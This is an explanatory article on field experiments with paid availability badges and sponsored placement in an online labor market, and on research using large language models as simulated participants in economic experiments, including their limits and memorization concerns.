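A platform also can't see whether a freelancer has time for another job. For more than a decade, a large online labor market let workers state their availability for free. At first, 45% said they had more than 30 hours a week. Before the next experiment, that share had risen to 88.6%, and these workers accepted employers' invitations no more often than those who had chosen "as needed". Workers benefit from invitations even when they decline them, so they had little reason to say they were busy.

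In *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) tested a paid signal of availability. In the summer of 2021, workers in some technical fields could rent an "Available Now" badge for about 30 cents a week. The badge didn't change their place in the search results. All 243,126 eligible workers could rent one, but only a random half of 84,425 employers could see the badges. Those employers made 2.63% more contracts per project than the other half (0.300 versus 0.292), and there was no sign that workers without badges lost invitations. Coauthor Diego Urraca is a pen name for an employee of the marketplace, which stays anonymous. *Advertising as Coordination* (Filippas, Horton and Urraca, 2023), an earlier draft, appears to describe the same experiment.

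The paper's model explains why the price matters. If the badge brings *g* more contacts, and a contact is worth *vₐ* to a worker with time to spare and *v_b* to a busy one, the price π separates them when

vₐg ≥ π ≥ v_b g

Each day with a badge brought about 0.04 more invitations, or 0.28 a week. At 30 cents a week, renting one paid off for anyone who valued an invitation at more than about $1.07. This calculation fits the data less closely than it seems to, because workers who rented badges already had more contracts than those who didn't. They also accepted more of their invitations, 53% against 44%, so the badge seems to have identified people who wanted more work, whether or not they were idle. Two years later, the same worker still got over 50% more invitations on days with a badge than on days without, although workers chose those days themselves.

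A second experiment let workers bid for one of three places at the top of an employer's list of applicants. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, randomly assigned 106,788 employers to different versions of the list. Some saw the paid applications on top with the label "Highly Interested", some saw them on top without the label, and some saw the list in its ordinary order. Paying raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 40.8%, or 1.2 percentage points. About 80% of the gain came from the position and the rest from the label.

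Employers made no more hires overall, so the workers who paid gained at the expense of those who didn't. The draft also found no detectable difference in pay or ratings after the hire. A later result may be more favorable. In *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, LaMontagne reports that employers who saw which applicants had paid were more likely to hire the same worker again. Filippas compared the idea to the "super like" on the dating app Tinder. He said it could work in other markets if they have enough people and the value of a match differs from person to person.

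Paid placement can also do harm. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) reports an experiment with 465,000 employers on another job platform, where moving workers with a "premium membership" to the top lowered hiring by 0.9%. The results probably differ because a membership isn't tied to a particular job, whereas workers in the bidding experiment chose which applications to pay for. But Filippas and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a 2% change in the chance of a hire, so they could easily have missed a 0.9% loss.

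*The Surprisingly Low Cost of Free Goods*, by Filippas, Horton and Zeckhauser, reports a large field experiment that gave users of an online marketplace a good that many of them already bought. Regular buyers' consumption rose by 17% of the amount they received, although they might have been expected to save their money and use no more than before. The authors' preferred explanation is that people who suddenly hold more than they need use some of it up quickly, in case it loses its value. The good was probably the coins that the site's users spend on job applications, which expire after a year, since the badge paper cites this study when describing them.

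## Language models as simulated participants in economic experiments

An experiment on a live marketplace needs the platform's cooperation and can take months. Filippas has also worked with Horton and Benjamin Manning of MIT on a much cheaper kind of experiment, in which the participants are replaced by a large language model (an AI system that is trained on text and answers written prompts). They describe it in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), a working paper last revised in February 2026.

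Horton wrote the first draft alone in January 2023 and ran its four simulations on OpenAI's GPT-3 for about $50 (Horton, 2023). Horton is also the only author on the EconPapers listing of the earlier NBER version, which first came out that April. Filippas and Manning were authors by the 2024 EC conference, whose proceedings contain a two-page version, *Large language models as economic agents* (Filippas, Horton and Manning, 2024). Filippas probably joined between April 2023 and the conference. According to the 2026 version, which has five simulations on newer models, all three authors contributed equally. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* has asked for revisions.

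### A model in place of the rational person

Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always does what serves her goals best. They give her preferences, a budget and some information, then work out what she would do. Horton and colleagues propose using a language model in the same way and call the result *Homo silicus*. In a prompt, the researcher specifies who the simulated person is and what she knows, describes a situation and asks for a choice. The researcher then runs the model many times and counts the answers, rather than deriving the answer by algebra.

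A language model's answers might resemble real ones because the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people discussing what to buy, how to bargain or whether to take a job. The text also includes most published social science. Further training makes the model follow instructions, so it can answer as a person with a given outlook.

Filippas and his coauthors compare these simulations to theory, even though the simulations look like experiments. Their example is the puzzle of why large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers. Suppose a simulated job seeker prefers the large firm and keeps mentioning layoffs and promotions. That wouldn't prove anything about real job seekers, but it would give a researcher a reason to measure job security and wage growth at firms of different sizes.

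A prompt is also more flexible than an equation. In a game where player B divides money between herself and player A, economists might write her satisfaction as

U = wπ_A + (1 − w)π_B

where π_A and π_B are the two payoffs and *w* is the weight she puts on A's, which can differ depending on whether she is ahead or behind. If the players turn out to be friends, or a third player joins, someone has to add terms and estimate them from new data. With a language model, the researcher just adds a sentence to the prompt.

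The drawback is that nobody can trace how a language model gets from the prompt to its answer, whereas readers can follow the steps in Filippas's algebraic models. The authors accept that language models are black boxes and write that their results "will still require empirical confirmation" with real people. They mainly recommend simulations for pilot work, such as testing a question's wording or estimating how many participants a study needs.

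### The price of a snow shovel

The paper's first simulation starts from a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. They asked people in Toronto and Vancouver about a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. About 82% called the increase unfair or very unfair.

Filippas and his coauthors put the question to GPT-4, but varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100) and assigned the model one of six political outlooks (socialist, leftist, liberal, moderate, conservative or libertarian). They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations, or 2,400 in all. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1, so the same prompt could produce different answers.

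Simulated socialists and leftists rated the price rises unfair or very unfair, while conservatives and libertarians were more lenient. Larger rises generally got worse ratings, but politics mattered far more than price. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), libertarians averaged 2.3 points above socialists, while a new price of $100 rather than $16 lowered the rating by only about half a point. In the paper's regressions, politics alone explains 80% of the variation in the answers and price alone explains 4%. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same, whereas real conservatives surely disagree with each other more than that.

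The simulation can't really test the 82% figure, because the predicted share depends on how many respondents of each political outlook it includes, and the original study did not report its participants' politics. Filippas and his coauthors suggest that the sample leaned left because it came from two big cities, but acknowledge that they can't know.

They also worried that the pattern might be specific to the shovel story, so they collected three more sets of about 2,400 answers each. For the first, they translated the question into ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Arabic. For the second, GPT-4 wrote ten versions that replaced the shovel with other products. The third used adversarial wordings meant to disrupt the pattern. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from that of the simulated moderates.

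| Outlook | Original wording | Ten languages | Altered versions | Adversarial wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Leftist | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Liberal | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Conservative | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Libertarian | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

Horton and colleagues write that they could not reverse the pattern and that left-leaning agents never rated the price rises as fairer than right-leaning agents did. This holds for the altered and adversarial versions but not for the translations, in which liberals were slightly more lenient than both moderates and conservatives. The researchers suggest that the labels mean different things in other languages, which seems plausible because "liberal" in much of Europe means someone who favors free markets.

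The result also depends on the model. In the 2023 draft, GPT-3's simulated conservatives judged every price increase unfair, even an increase to $16, while its moderates accepted both $16 and $20. Horton suggested the gap between conservatives and libertarians as a subject for further research. With GPT-4, conservatives were more lenient than moderates, so research following up the first result would probably have studied a quirk of GPT-3.

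### The other four simulations

In the dictator games, from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, one player chooses between two divisions of money, such as $600 for herself and $400 for the other player, or $300 and $700. Without instructions about preferences, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek chose quite differently from people. Llama tended to choose selfishly, while the others tended to choose the largest total. When the prompt told the models to care only about fairness, the total or their own payoff, their choices nearly always matched the instruction.

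The simulation of status quo bias repeats a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, later Filippas's coauthor. In that study, people dividing a safety budget between cars and highways favored whichever split they were told was the current one. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek all showed the same bias. Presenting a split as the current one multiplied the odds of choosing it over any given alternative by about 2.5 with GPT-4, but only 1.4 with GPT-4o.

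The lottery simulation concerns a known pattern in how people misjudge gambles, such as overvaluing small chances of winning. Ryan Oprea found in 2024 that people make similar errors on equally complicated problems that involve no risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek also behaved similarly with and without risk. The three more capable models made the errors most clearly when the prompt said they were "very bad at math", which the authors read as tentative support for Oprea's view that complexity causes them.

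In the hiring simulation, 43 models chose between two dishwasher applicants, one with a year's experience and one with none. A $15 minimum wage raised the average experience of the worker hired by about one month, or three months if the prompt mentioned a typical wage of $12. Horton's field experiment on real employers found an effect in the same direction. The simulation's design makes this result likely, because in four of the six pairs the minimum wage made both applicants ask for $15, so even a slight preference for experience was enough to determine the choice.

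All the models named here are now old, including the GPT-4 used in the snow-shovel study. The authors expected this and released an open-source package that lets other researchers rerun the simulations on newer models. They also posted the code for each simulation on the website of Expected Parrot, a company that offers simulated customers for user research.

The paper discloses that all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot and that Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The disclosure gives no further detail about Filippas's interest. Y Combinator's *Expected Parrot* page names Horton and Robin Horton as the company's founders. Because the authors stand to gain if more people adopt the method, outside tests are more important.

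### What memorization could explain

A model might reproduce a famous experiment simply because the results were in its training text. Horton checked this in 2023 by asking GPT-3 what share of people had chosen a particular option in four of the dictator games. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the correct figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. The newer models were almost certainly trained on the study, but they weren't just repeating its results, because they failed to play like the original participants when the prompt gave them no preferences.

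The reworded shovel questions are further evidence against plain recitation. But they can't rule out that GPT-4 has picked up a stereotype, since plenty of text describes socialists as hostile to price rises and libertarians as relaxed about them. Only answers from real socialists and libertarians can show whether the stereotype is accurate or a caricature. Horton and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They also argue that some memorization is useful, just as a student who has learned the definition of an equilibrium can apply it to new games. This works only if what the model has learned is correct, and a simulation may well repeat a published finding that is wrong.

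In their most ambitious test, they looked for the mix of selfish, efficient and fair-minded agents that best matched real people's choices in the dictator games. For GPT-4o, it was 53% selfish, 37% efficient and 10% fair-minded. They then used these mixes to predict choices in a different set of games with two stages. The mean squared error fell by about half, from 0.182 to 0.094, but the predicted share of people choosing an option was still typically off by about 31 percentage points. The two-stage games also come from the same 2002 study, so they weren't new to the models either.

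Simulations are so cheap to run that a researcher can keep changing the prompt until she gets the answer she wants. Filippas and his coauthors recommend reporting results for many versions of a prompt and publishing all the code. Both practices help, but published code contains only the prompts the researcher kept.

A subtler problem is that changing one fact in a prompt may change what the model assumes about other facts. In the hiring simulation, a model that doesn't know the typical wage may infer it from the applicants' requested wages, so raising the minimum wage could also raise the model's estimate of the typical wage. This may be why the effect was larger when the prompt stated a typical wage. The authors reply that human participants fill in missing facts too.

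### How well simulations predict real people

A better test for memorization uses experiments whose results came out after the model's training text ends. For *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments appeared after GPT-4's training text ended. They had GPT-4 answer as the participants in each condition and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), used slightly different data and reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

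This strongly supports using simulations to decide which experiments to run, but it gives less support for trusting the size of a simulated effect, because simulated effects exactly twice as large as the real ones would still correlate perfectly with them.

Language models have done much worse at simulating particular people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then had the people and their twins take part in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure where random answers scored 0.629 and the same model without personal information scored 0.734. The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers compare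 to the error from surveying about ten people. The twins' answers varied less than people's, much as GPT-4's simulated conservatives agreed with each other too often.

The two results are compatible because a model can predict which of two messages will persuade more people without predicting who will be persuaded, and most of the *Homo silicus* simulations concern averages. Horton and colleagues also argue against relying on biographical details. They cite work by Manning and Horton in which adding hobbies or favorite TV shows hardly improved predictions in the dictator games, whereas adding explicit goals such as fairness improved them.

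Even the average simulated response can be wrong in games of strategy. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all now old models, on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They concluded that the models were not yet good imitators of either real people or *Homo economicus*.

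Newer models may be able to forecast experimental results without simulating participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, most of them randomized trials, and asked them directly to predict the size of each effect. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. This shows that a current model can forecast results it has not seen, but not that simulated participants would produce equally good forecasts. Asking directly may well be simpler for a researcher who only wants to know the size of an effect. A simulation also produces individual answers, which are more useful for finding out whether participants will misread a question.
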